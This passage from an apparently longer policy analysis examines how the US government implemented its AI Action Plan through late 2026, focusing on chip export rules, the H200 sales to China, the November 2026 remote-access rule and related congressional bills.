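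Some of the projects also predated the plan. The Energy Department had identified 16 federal sites for data centres in April 2025, and the White House promised to build up a shared computing programme for researchers that dated from Biden's term. The Diplomat's *In Some Ways, Trump’s New AI Action Plan Actually Looks Familiar* (2025) describes the plan as Biden's policies with Trumpian additions, and Just Security finds continuity in the support for AI companies, government use of AI and faster permits. This continuity is consistent with both explanations, because Lindblom expected officials to start from existing policy, but two presidents who both wanted to beat China would also do many of the same things. What officials gave up to pursue their declared aim is better evidence.

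### What agencies had done by late 2026

The most thorough check is *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, which examines 103 recommendations as of 27 August 2026. Agencies had completed a public administrative output for 7, partly implemented 54 and begun work on 9. The Wilson Center could not verify the other 33 from public sources. Agencies had therefore got at least partway with 59 per cent of the list, mostly by publishing guidance, asking for information, announcing grants or choosing sites. The Wilson Center found much less evidence of money spent, workers trained or power delivered.

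These totals barely distinguish the two readings, because any government can publish guidance faster than it can build a power line. Comparing the recommendations by what carrying them out would have required is more useful.

| Recommendation | Cost or opposition | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate American and foreign models | Small | Carried out in large part |
| Give federal staff AI tools | Small | Carried out in large part |
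| Sell complete AI systems to allies | Staff and public finance | First packages chosen in November 2026 |
| Speed up permits and open federal land | Weaker environmental review, local opposition | Partly carried out |
| Expand the power grid | Billions of dollars, possibly higher bills | Begun |
| Create a financial market for computing power | Small for the government | No federal market by August 2026 |
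| Enforce the screening of synthetic DNA orders | New duties for laboratories and suppliers | No new mechanism by August 2026 |
| Control the components of chipmaking machines | Lost sales, Chinese retaliation | No major change by August 2026 |
| Deny advanced chips to adversaries | Lost sales, friction with Beijing | Contradicted by sales to China, with tighter enforcement elsewhere |
| Put AI research first in federal investment | Federal spending | New programmes alongside wider cuts |

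The recommendations that cost little were carried out fairly well. CAISI published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and, with its British counterpart, assessed the hacking ability of a third, Kimi K3. According to GovCIO Media's *One Year Later*, the government launched a free AI platform for all agencies in August 2025, and the Pentagon's platform had passed 1.5 million users by June 2026. The evaluations' effect on decisions is less clear. The Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies used them. In *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, Whitford and Dress (2026) concluded that the White House had departed from the plan in its response to security vulnerabilities.

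The export programme matters more because it is the most direct attempt to build the largest ecosystem. By July 2026 companies had submitted 78 applications, three times as many as officials expected. *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026) quotes the Commerce official David Fogel calling it "a race America has to win". Officials warned that Commerce and the State Department had too few staff for the work. As of late August, the Wilson Center had found no public financing commitment for any selected package.

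Commerce named the first 33 groups of companies on 16 November 2026, almost 16 months after the plan. By then the administration was calling AI "Super Intelligence" and had renamed the export programme to match. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports that members get help from American diplomats, faster export-control reviews and priority referrals for federal finance. But Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, had warned that the government might approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. Salesforce, one of the companies chosen, already supported government work in more than 30 countries. From 30 November companies could also apply for help with a single deal without offering the full stack. This made the programme easier to use but weakened the original idea of tying a country to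 a complete American system.

On the day it named those groups, Commerce also announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in foreign data centres (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). This is consistent with the plan's combination of promoting exports and restricting them, but also with two offices in one department doing their separate jobs.

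The recommendations that would have hurt China most made little progress. When the plan came out, Just Security found that the administration had done little to enforce the chip controls, despite a recent *Financial Times* report that smugglers had taken at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia processors to China in three months. Just Security suggested that the administration was avoiding steps that might anger Beijing while it sought access to rare earths and a presidential visit. The plan's proposed controls on the components of chipmaking machines would have been one such step. More than a year later, the Wilson Center found no major revision of Biden's controls on chipmaking equipment. When Kratsios summarised the plan for Congress in January 2026, he named removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology as its three priorities, and did not include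 keeping chips from China.

Officials also neglected the biosecurity recommendation, which had nothing to do with Beijing. Biden's government had required federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that attest to screening their orders for dangerous sequences. The Action Plan called for an enforcement mechanism instead of voluntary attestation. A year later, the Wilson Center found no such mechanism, while Biden's framework still applied. The muddling-through explanation predicts that policy replacements will be left unfinished in this way.

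### Power, people and research money

The administration worked hardest on power and permits. It put a data-centre expansion in Richmond, Virginia, and a technology campus in Ohio into FAST-41, a federal process for speeding up permits for large projects. The Energy Department chose four of its sites for a first round of data centres and offered about $1.9 billion for improvements to transmission lines. Federal regulators ordered all six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for connecting data centres. But the Wilson Center found no completed data centres, new power supply or shorter waits that it could credit to the plan. It blamed this more on the difficulty of building in the United States than on the administration.

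Washington doesn't control much of this process. State and local governments decide where data centres can go and what electricity costs. Brookings' *Making America great again?* says that the city council of Chandler, Arizona, unanimously rejected a data centre on the day in December 2025 that Trump signed an order against state AI laws. It also cites reports that local opposition has stalled or blocked more than $60 billion of projects. China's central government faces fewer such obstacles, and many Chinese data centres pay less than half as much for electricity as American ones.

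The energy policy gives some support to the race reading. Leslie Abrahams, an energy specialist at CSIS, objected that the administration had put speed above everything else and that households might pay for grid connections built for technology companies. An administration that accepts this risk evidently wants data centres badly. But it already wanted to cut environmental rules and build more power plants, and AI gave it another reason. Biden's officials had compromised more by requiring the new power to be clean. The Action Plan had no such aim and rejected what it called "radical climate dogma".

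Immigration is a harder test, because the race conflicted with something Trump's supporters cared about. The plan does not mention immigration. Just Security notes that about half of the AI researchers with doctorates in the United States were born abroad, and that immigrants founded almost two-thirds of the top AI start-ups. Most of those founders had arrived on student visas. According to Brookings, international student arrivals in August 2025 were about 19 per cent lower than a year earlier, the largest drop outside the pandemic. Arrivals from India fell by 44 per cent and from China by 12 per cent.

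One month of arrivals does not show that AI companies have run short of researchers, and Brookings says that many foreign researchers remain in the country. Still, the figures fit poorly with the race explanation. Fear of espionage could be a reason to keep out Chinese students as part of a race, but it does not apply to Indian students, whose numbers fell much more. Biden had used his AI memorandum to speed up visas for foreign specialists, whereas Trump's officials made it harder for skilled immigrants to enter. Just Security attributes the plan's silence on skilled immigration to the split between the technology industry and the president's political base.

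The administration's research policy was more mixed. The National Science Foundation announced a $400 million network of automated laboratories, $380 million of it from its own budget, and its shared computing programme had supported more than 600 research teams by August 2026. But Brookings reports cuts to federal research funding during Trump's first year back in office. In a March 2025 survey by the journal *Nature*, about three-quarters of more than 1,600 researchers in the United States were considering leaving the country. The survey is weaker evidence against a race than the cuts, because it came before the plan and people who consider leaving often stay. Under Biden, Congress had funded less research than the White House wanted, whereas under Trump the White House itself opposed much of that spending.

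### The tariff exemption

Trump raised American tariffs to their highest level since the 1930s, but made an exception for AI by exempting many of the goods that data centres need. Thompson, in *Trump's AI Policy Is Indefensible*, puts the largest exemption at $34 billion of imported computers and parts a month. A 20 per cent tariff on those imports, for example, would have raised $6.8 billion a month if companies had kept buying the same amount. Data centre builders still faced tariffs on steel and some copper, and Navin Girishankar of CSIS warned that frequent tariff changes made it harder to rely on foreign chip suppliers.

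This exemption is some of the best evidence for the race reading. Thompson, a journalist, thinks opposition to foreign goods may be Trump's most sincerely held view, yet Trump set it aside for the one industry in which he claimed to be racing China. But Thompson thinks the White House has no unified economic theory and that officials improvise in their own areas, and he suspects Trump mainly wanted to protect the stock market, which depended heavily on AI companies. He also suggests that policy might have been protectionist and opposed to selling the best chips abroad if Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had been AI adviser instead of Sacks. Lutnick is a poor example, because he publicly defended selling chips to China by saying its developers would become "addicted" to American technology. The stock-market explanation is stronger, because it explains the exemption without reference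 to China.

Invented probabilities, like those used earlier for chip sales, can show how to weigh immigration against tariffs. If the chance of new restrictions on skilled immigrants were 0.2 under the race reading and 0.5 under muddling through, the restrictions would favour muddling through by a factor of 2.5. If the chance of a tariff exemption for computers were 0.9 under the race reading and 0.6 under muddling through, because investors and technology companies would press for one anyway, the exemption would favour the race reading by a factor of 1.5. If the two decisions were independent, together they would favour muddling through by a factor of about 1.7, and someone who began with even odds would then give muddling through a probability of about 63 per cent.

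The administration put the Action Plan's aim ahead of environmental review and the president's own tariffs, but not ahead of his immigration policy, his research cuts or his wish for a trade deal with Beijing. If the strategy was dominance over China, the trade deal should have been the first of these to give way. A supporter of the race reading could fairly object that no government puts one aim above everything else, and that restricting immigration no more disproves a race than Biden's climate rules did. But that objection gives up the claim that decisions serve a single aim.

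## Selling Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips to China

The conflict between beating China and trading with it was sharpest over two Nvidia chips. In April 2025 the Trump administration closed a gap that Biden's officials had left. It told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, and sales stopped. In July, a week before the Action Plan came out, the administration said it would grant the licences.

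In August 2025 Trump first wanted 20 per cent of the revenue from Nvidia's H20 sales to China, Bauerle Danzman reports, but settled for 15 per cent after negotiating with the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. AMD, a smaller American chip designer, got the same terms. On 8 December, according to the legal news service JD Supra, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, and AMD its comparable MI325X, in return for 25 per cent. BIS added a procedure for these sales to its rules on 15 January 2026, nine months after the government had blocked sales of the much weaker H20.

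Nvidia's published specifications show the size of the difference. The processing score below is the one BIS has used since 2022, calculated here for 8-bit numbers.

| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations a second | Processing score | Memory speed (gigabytes a second) | Licence policy for China from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Case-by-case review |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review |
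| B300, Nvidia's best chip at the time | About 4,500 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The H200 calculates six to seven times as fast as the H20 and a little under half as fast as the B300. The chips differ much less in memory speed. Running a finished model often depends more on memory speed than on calculation, so the H20 was already useful for that. The H200 was a large improvement for training new models, which depends more on calculation.

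### What BIS required of sellers and buyers

The Bureau of Industry and Security set the new limit to fit chips already on the market. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies case-by-case review to chips that score below 21,000 and move data to and from memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. It names the H200 and the MI325X as examples, and the MI325X scores only just under the limit. Biden's ban had begun at 4,800, and chips above that score still needed a licence under the new policy.

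One of several conditions for case-by-case review is a cap on volume. The total computing power of a product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States since that product went on sale. If Nvidia had sold American customers a million H200s, for example, it could send up to 500,000 to China. Because the count begins at launch, the cap was already high when the rule took effect, but it would grow slowly if American buyers moved on to newer chips.

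The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay any American order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. Before the chips leave the United States, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm the chips' performance. The laboratory cannot have a financial stake in any party to the sale.

The remaining conditions concern the buyer. The chips may not go to military or weapons users, and the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent such users from renting the chips over the internet. The exporter must list expected remote users from China, Russia and six other places. Unless BIS agrees, a Chinese cloud company may not share the weights of a model trained on the chips with anyone not named in the application. BIS promised to check the exporters' claims routinely. It can fairly easily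 check sales figures and laboratory results, but it would struggle to find out who was using a data centre in China.

Everything else stayed under a presumption of denial, including sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China and shipments to China from third countries. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, therefore had a better chance of getting a licence for an H200 in Guangdong than for one in Malaysia.

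### A tariff on chips passing through

The day before the rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on advanced chips. His proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumer products, public bodies and several other uses in the United States. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains that the duty applies to chips that enter the country but are not meant for use there.

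The tax makes sense because BIS had just created a supply of chips that enter the United States and are then exported. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan and could ship it straight to China, but BIS offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, after testing there. The chips therefore have to pass through American customs. An importer who sends goods abroad again can normally reclaim the duty, but Trump's proclamation rules out that refund, so the Treasury keeps the money.

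This arrangement also turned a payment for permission to export into an import duty. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and some commentators still regard the 25 per cent as an illegal fee for a licence. The proclamation's stated reason for the tariff is that American factories fully make only about 10 per cent of the chips the country needs, but a duty that exempts nearly every chip Americans use gives companies little reason to build factories. Clifford (2026), in *White House Details Chip Import Tariff Order Under Section 232*, pointed readers to a Bloomberg headline that described the tariff as part of the Nvidia deal.

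### The argument over selling

In April 2026 Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a BIS press release that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang was defending his company's revenue, so Kessler's statement is better evidence of what the government wanted, and it closely matches the Action Plan's definition of success.

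Trump himself gave other reasons. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes him as saying that the policy would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers. These reasons aren't specific to AI, since a president could also give them for selling soybeans to China.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, came closest to describing the sales as a strategy against China, but he was complaining that it had failed. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) cites a headline in which Sacks said China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing the American strategy. Refusing to buy the chips would defeat that strategy only if its aim was to make Chinese companies use American chips. This market version of the strategy depends on Beijing's cooperation, while an export ban does not.

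Former Biden officials responded that the United States should deny China the chips. "This decision is nuts," Sullivan told *The New York Times* in December, adding that the United States was giving away its advantage. The disagreement depends partly on how many chips Huawei can make. If Huawei can supply everything Chinese companies want, each H200 sold in China takes a sale from Huawei. If demand exceeds that supply, Chinese companies will buy both Huawei's and Nvidia's chips, and the H200s will add to China's computing power. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese companies still faced growing demand for AI computing, which favours Sullivan's side.

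In January 2026 Sullivan and Tal Feldman wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that much of the decision depends on whether AI is accelerating towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at all mental tasks, or will level off for a long time. They argued that if superintelligence is achievable, rivals could not quickly imitate it, and Washington should tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain as far as it can enforce them. Delaying rivals by a few years could then give the United States a permanent advantage.

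Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) accepts this framing but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that progress from building ever larger models has stalled and that models are becoming commodities that differ mainly in price and ease of use. If so, a ban would give up the high end of the world's largest chip market for very little benefit. It also points out that the Chinese company Zhipu built GLM-5, which has similar coding abilities to American models, entirely on Chinese chips.

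The first half of that argument has become less convincing since it was made in February 2026. AI has advanced quickly, which by the commentary's own reasoning weakens the case for selling. The point about GLM-5 still holds because it concerns what Chinese companies can do without American chips, not how fast the whole field is moving.

The framing also helps explain the officials' behaviour. Someone who expected superintelligence within a few years, and wanted the United States to have it first, would have been very reluctant to sell the H200 at any price. Biden's officials took the possibility of superintelligence that soon seriously. The historian Chris Miller, cited in the Brookings commentary, traces the 2022 controls to the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. Trump's officials defended the sales by citing markets, jobs and taxpayers.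 Either they did not expect superintelligence soon, or they did not treat the prospect as decisive.

### What the government's share adds

In the denial version, the harm comes from China having the chips, and a payment to the Treasury does not change that. The payment could reduce sales by raising the price, but an official who wanted fewer chips in China could refuse licences or lower the cap, and would have no reason to prefer a tax.

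The payment fits the market version even less well. If Chinese buyers bear the cost, American chips become more expensive compared with Huawei's, even though the aim was to win customers from Huawei. If Nvidia bears it, the company earns less from the sales to spend on American research. A government that sincerely wanted China to depend on American chips would let Nvidia charge as little as it liked.

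The sums were also small. The most that Nvidia is known to have earned from these licensed sales in one quarter is $2.4 billion. The government's 25% share of that would be $600 million, which it spends in about an hour. Two possible explanations for the share don't involve beating China. The government may still have wanted the money, as Bauerle Danzman argues, or the share may have made the sales easier for Trump to defend at home.

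### From ten approved buyers to no shipments

Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Brookings reported in late February that no chips had yet been delivered, because American security reviews were continuing and Beijing had not settled its own import rules. By August ByteDance and Tencent had taken the first deliveries, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* in Tom's Hardware. Most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which did not have enough power to run them.

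Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Beijing, which wanted to reduce its reliance on American technology, was withholding approval for large imports. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each.

On 17 November, Nvidia's Colette Kress told investors that the company had stopped shipping China its licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. She said Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of these chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October and did not expect any such sales in the next quarter. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

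The possible reasons included Beijing's blocking of most imports, anger in Congress, and the Commerce Department's rule on Chinese companies' data centres abroad, issued the day before Kress spoke. But the administration had not withdrawn its permission. American chips stopped going to China because of decisions by Nvidia and Beijing, so the halt is not evidence that Washington had returned to a policy of denying China the chips.

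### Congress tries to restore the limits

Members of Congress from both parties had opposed the sales well before the scandal. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a think tank that studies US-European relations, wrote in early 2026 that the White House assumed it could shape China's technological rise but not stop it, while Congress still treated denying China advanced technology as possible and necessary. She argued that American policy signalled support for both goals without committing to either.

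In 2025 the proposed GAIN AI Act nearly passed as part of the annual defence bill, but Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support and Congress removed it. Its supporters tried again the next summer. The Republican senator Jim Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill for 2027, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported in July. The bill contained three export-control measures that month, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

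The scandal gave these measures much more momentum. On 12 November, House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was growing consensus in Congress on limiting chip exports to China (The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). Nvidia reinstated Huang, whom Trump had vouched for, 11 days after he resigned. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that documents showed the administration had approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to attach three bills to the defence package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed.

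| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of chips of the Blackwell class, such as the B300, to China for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips; restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad |
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad |
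| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines, after giving those countries 150 days to bring their own controls into line |

BIS already presumes it will deny licences for Blackwell chips, so the ban on them would mainly stop the president from approving them as he approved the H200. BIS would still review H200 licences case by case, but Congress would have 30 days to object to each one. Under the MATCH Act, Washington would try to tighten the controls on chipmaking equipment, which the administration had largely left as they were under Biden.

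Trump could veto the defence bill, but Darrell West of Brookings told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign it because he wants its money for defence and the war with Iran. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, saw as high as a 65 per cent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. He expected a bargain in which Trump kept Huang at Nvidia and Congress gained more control over exports.

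### The reversals and the predictions

Neither version of the race explanation accounts for all of the chip rules. The goal of denying China chips explains the April 2025 licence requirement for the H20, but not the decision eight months later to allow sales of the H200, which is more than six times as fast. The goal of winning market share explains the sales, but not the April requirement, the government's share of the revenue or the cap on volume.

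A supporter of the market version could answer that officials made a mistake in April and soon corrected it, and that the best policy is to sell China good chips while keeping the best ones at home. Several of the January conditions fit this answer. BIS gave American customers priority and kept the B300 from China. But letting China buy chips that are a generation old is close to the "sliding scale" that Sullivan rejected in 2022. A government could adopt such a policy to help win a race, but it could also have other reasons.

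Counting the decisions gives a similarly mixed result. The April refusal, the July reversal and the December approval are separate choices, while the August deal and the January rule mostly filled in their terms. With the invented probabilities used earlier for chip sales, a refusal followed by two sales has a probability of 0.096 under muddling through (0.60 × 0.40 × 0.40) and 0.0765 under the race reading (half of 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.10 plus half of 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.60). That favours muddling through by a factor of only about 1.25. The market version of the race reading alone gives 0.144 and is favoured over muddling through by a factor of 1.5, so anyone who had committed to it before April 2025 could fairly claim some success. The count leaves out the government's share, which works against the market version's aim.

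The timing is better evidence for muddling through. Reuters reports that the H200 decision came after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang, rather than after news of progress at Huawei. Kessler did say controls should change as technology does, but he said it when BIS published the rule, five weeks after Trump announced the decision.

The form of the January rule also looks like Lindblom's method. BIS kept Biden's control list and changed the default for some of the chips on it, a small edit with a very large effect. Biden's major amendments all tightened the controls, while Trump both tightened and loosened them within a year.

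Congress was more consistent in supporting the denial of chips to China than the White House was in supporting any policy. Its members pursued new limits in 2025 and again in the summer of 2026, before the scandal. The scandal was both a political shock and new information about Chinese access to American chips, so the administration's response is more informative than the scandal itself. An administration committed to denial could easily have used it to withdraw the January rule, but in early December BIS was still reviewing H200 licences case by case.

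## Chips for other countries, from the Gulf deals to the rule of November 2026

A Chinese company could use Nvidia's best chips without bringing them into China. It could rent time on a B300 in Malaysia, send its data there over the internet and download the finished model. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how companies such as Singapore-based Megaspeed International built data centres across South-East Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies.

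Renting chips was generally legal because of how BIS defined an export. In January 2009 it advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export controls, and it repeated this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Biden's officials kept that interpretation when they banned chip sales to China in October 2022. A year later they stopped the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies from buying chips without a licence, but the subsidiaries could still rent them.

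The January 2026 rule on the H200 made the gap look odder, because BIS now wanted to know who would be renting time on an H200 in Guangdong, while a Chinese company could rent the much faster B300 abroad. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) mentions a Shanghai start-up that used Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an arrangement in Indonesia. In January the House of Representatives also voted 369 to 22 to bring remote access under export controls, but the bill had not become law by November.

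### Eighteen months without a replacement

The Diffusion Rule would have limited these rentals indirectly, by capping the number of chips that Malaysia and about 120 other countries could buy. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a formal repeal and a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, reported that BIS dropped the rule partly because it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

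On the same day, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export law. The two announcements fit the market version of the race reading quite well, since Washington was making American chips easier to buy and Chinese ones riskier to use. That version does not explain why the formal repeal took another 18 months.

The delay left companies unsure which legal text applied, because the Diffusion Rule had also rewritten some older requirements. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, in November 2025 whether the announcement itself counted as a rule. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, thought the GAO's eventual decision had added to the confusion, and noted that the GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything.

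BIS confirmed only on 31 May 2026 that Chinese-owned companies outside China still needed a licence to buy advanced chips. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* dates that requirement to 2023 and says it had never lapsed. But BIS told "bona fide" data-centre operators that they could, until further notice, keep using chips supplied contrary to its guidance. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* notes that BIS did not define "bona fide". Officials kept an old rule but enforced it only in part, as muddling through predicts.

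BIS had nearly issued a replacement a few months earlier. On 26 February 2026 it sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), that office announced on 13 March that BIS had withdrawn the rule. The government's published agenda described the project as a simpler framework for the secure use of American AI abroad, but Esposito and Sergi describe the draft as a further restriction on global chip sales. They cite a former official who thought the administration was still divided over how to achieve dominance in AI.

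If the former official was right, the withdrawal is not evidence that the administration had no aim, because people who agree on dominance can still disagree about whether to sell chips widely or guard them closely. But the disagreement left the administration with neither policy. It had dropped Biden's limits without replacing them, and meanwhile billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to the Reuters report *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026).

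### Half a million chips a year

While the general rule was unsettled, the administration negotiated with countries one at a time, starting with the Gulf states. In May 2025 Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy, arranged for the United States to lift restrictions on chip exports to a technology company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). According to Bauerle Danzman, Biden's government had required that company to get rid of its Huawei hardware and accept strict security conditions. She sees private gain as a motive for deals like Witkoff's.

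The UAE secured access to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Saudi Arabia received a comparable arrangement as part of a $600 billion investment package. Both countries would have faced national caps under the Diffusion Rule.

The Gulf agreements make sense in the market version. The Gulf has money and energy, and a country that fills its data centres with Nvidia chips is less likely to buy from Huawei. If China's access to chips matters most, the agreements look riskier, but good enough safeguards could still make them defensible. South Korea's experience is harder to explain. Biden had exempted the country from his caps, but Bauerle Danzman reports that the Commerce Department now wanted it to invest in American data centres in return for chips, and that officials cited the Gulf deals as their model.

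A government trying to spread American technology would not normally make that technology harder for a close ally to buy. Korean money would at least add computing power in the United States, which could help in a race. The money would also suit a president who wanted foreign investment of any kind, and the administration was asking for investment in many negotiations unrelated to AI.

### What the November rule requires

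The Bureau of Industry and Security published the replacement for the Diffusion Rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later.

Its main provision applies to data centres anywhere in the world. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined processing score of 12 million. An H200 scores 15,832, so 758 of them would exceed it. BIS counts a chip's highest score in any number format. The B300's highest is about 60,000, on 4-bit numbers, so about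 200 of them would reach the threshold.

That is a low limit for companies that train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips. A Chinese company might try to stay below it by renting 190 B300s from each of 30 operators, but 30 clusters with only slow links between them would be a poor substitute for one large cluster. If the operators linked their data centres to work as a unit, BIS would count them together.

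If a data centre begins to serve Chinese companies above the threshold after buying its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions".

The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. An American cloud company can therefore get chips for a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can, though the limit on Chinese customers still applies to it.

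BIS also made an exception to the data-centre limit for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that online shops and social media show their users. It said these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception could be hard to police because the same chips can run recommender systems and develop large AI models, and ByteDance does both. An operator would have to find out both who its tenant was and what the tenant was running.

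Another provision gives chip factories fewer ways to show that a customer's design falls outside the controls, which makes it harder for Chinese designers to have TSMC make their chips. The rule also finally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, which took quite a different approach.

| | Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where advanced chips need a licence | Worldwide, with exceptions | The countries covered before 2025, plus five more |
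| Limits on volume | National caps for about 120 countries | No national caps; a threshold for data centres serving Chinese companies |
| Weights of the most advanced closed models | Controlled | Not controlled |
| Enforcement | None | From 19 November 2026, with 90 days for existing rentals |

The Gulf states are not among the five named countries, but BIS restored the licence requirements that had covered them before the Diffusion Rule. It also kept that rule's worldwide reach over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. Like Lindblom's administrator, BIS reused parts of the existing system, although its limit on remote access broke with the position it had held since 2009.

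BIS will review applications from these data centres case by case, so the new limit is less strict than it sounds. A Chinese-owned company that wants to buy a B300 in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial, but a data centre that wants to rent the same chip to that company does not. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, still expected the rule to affect China much more than blacklisting a single company would.

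The resale market gave an early sign of the rule's effect. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that the vendor GPU Mart credited the rule with a surge in B300 sales, though a vendor has an interest in talking up demand. Resale can also move chips from data centres that BIS can identify to buyers it can't identify. A seller in Shenzhen said he had customers in Russia and Iran.

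### A Commerce rule that Commerce did not write

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally drafts chip rules and then asks other departments for their views. This time, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work on technology at the State Department, called this unprecedented. He took the wording as proof that Commerce had resisted to the end and that the White House had forced it to publish the rule.

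The quarrel had become public three days earlier. US officials suspected Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which would be illegal, although renting chips to Chinese customers was legal. The company denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable laws. On 12 November Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury, State and Defense Departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. He said the decision belonged to Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*.

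Bessent spoke of AI as a race and complained that any leak of chips helped China and hurt American companies. Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed* (2026) also quotes him saying that Trump had made it "very clear" that China should get no Nvidia chips above the H100. But 11 months earlier Trump had approved sales of the H200, the H100's successor, and BIS was still reviewing licences for it. Either Bessent misdescribed Trump's policy or Trump had told him something that contradicted the published rules.

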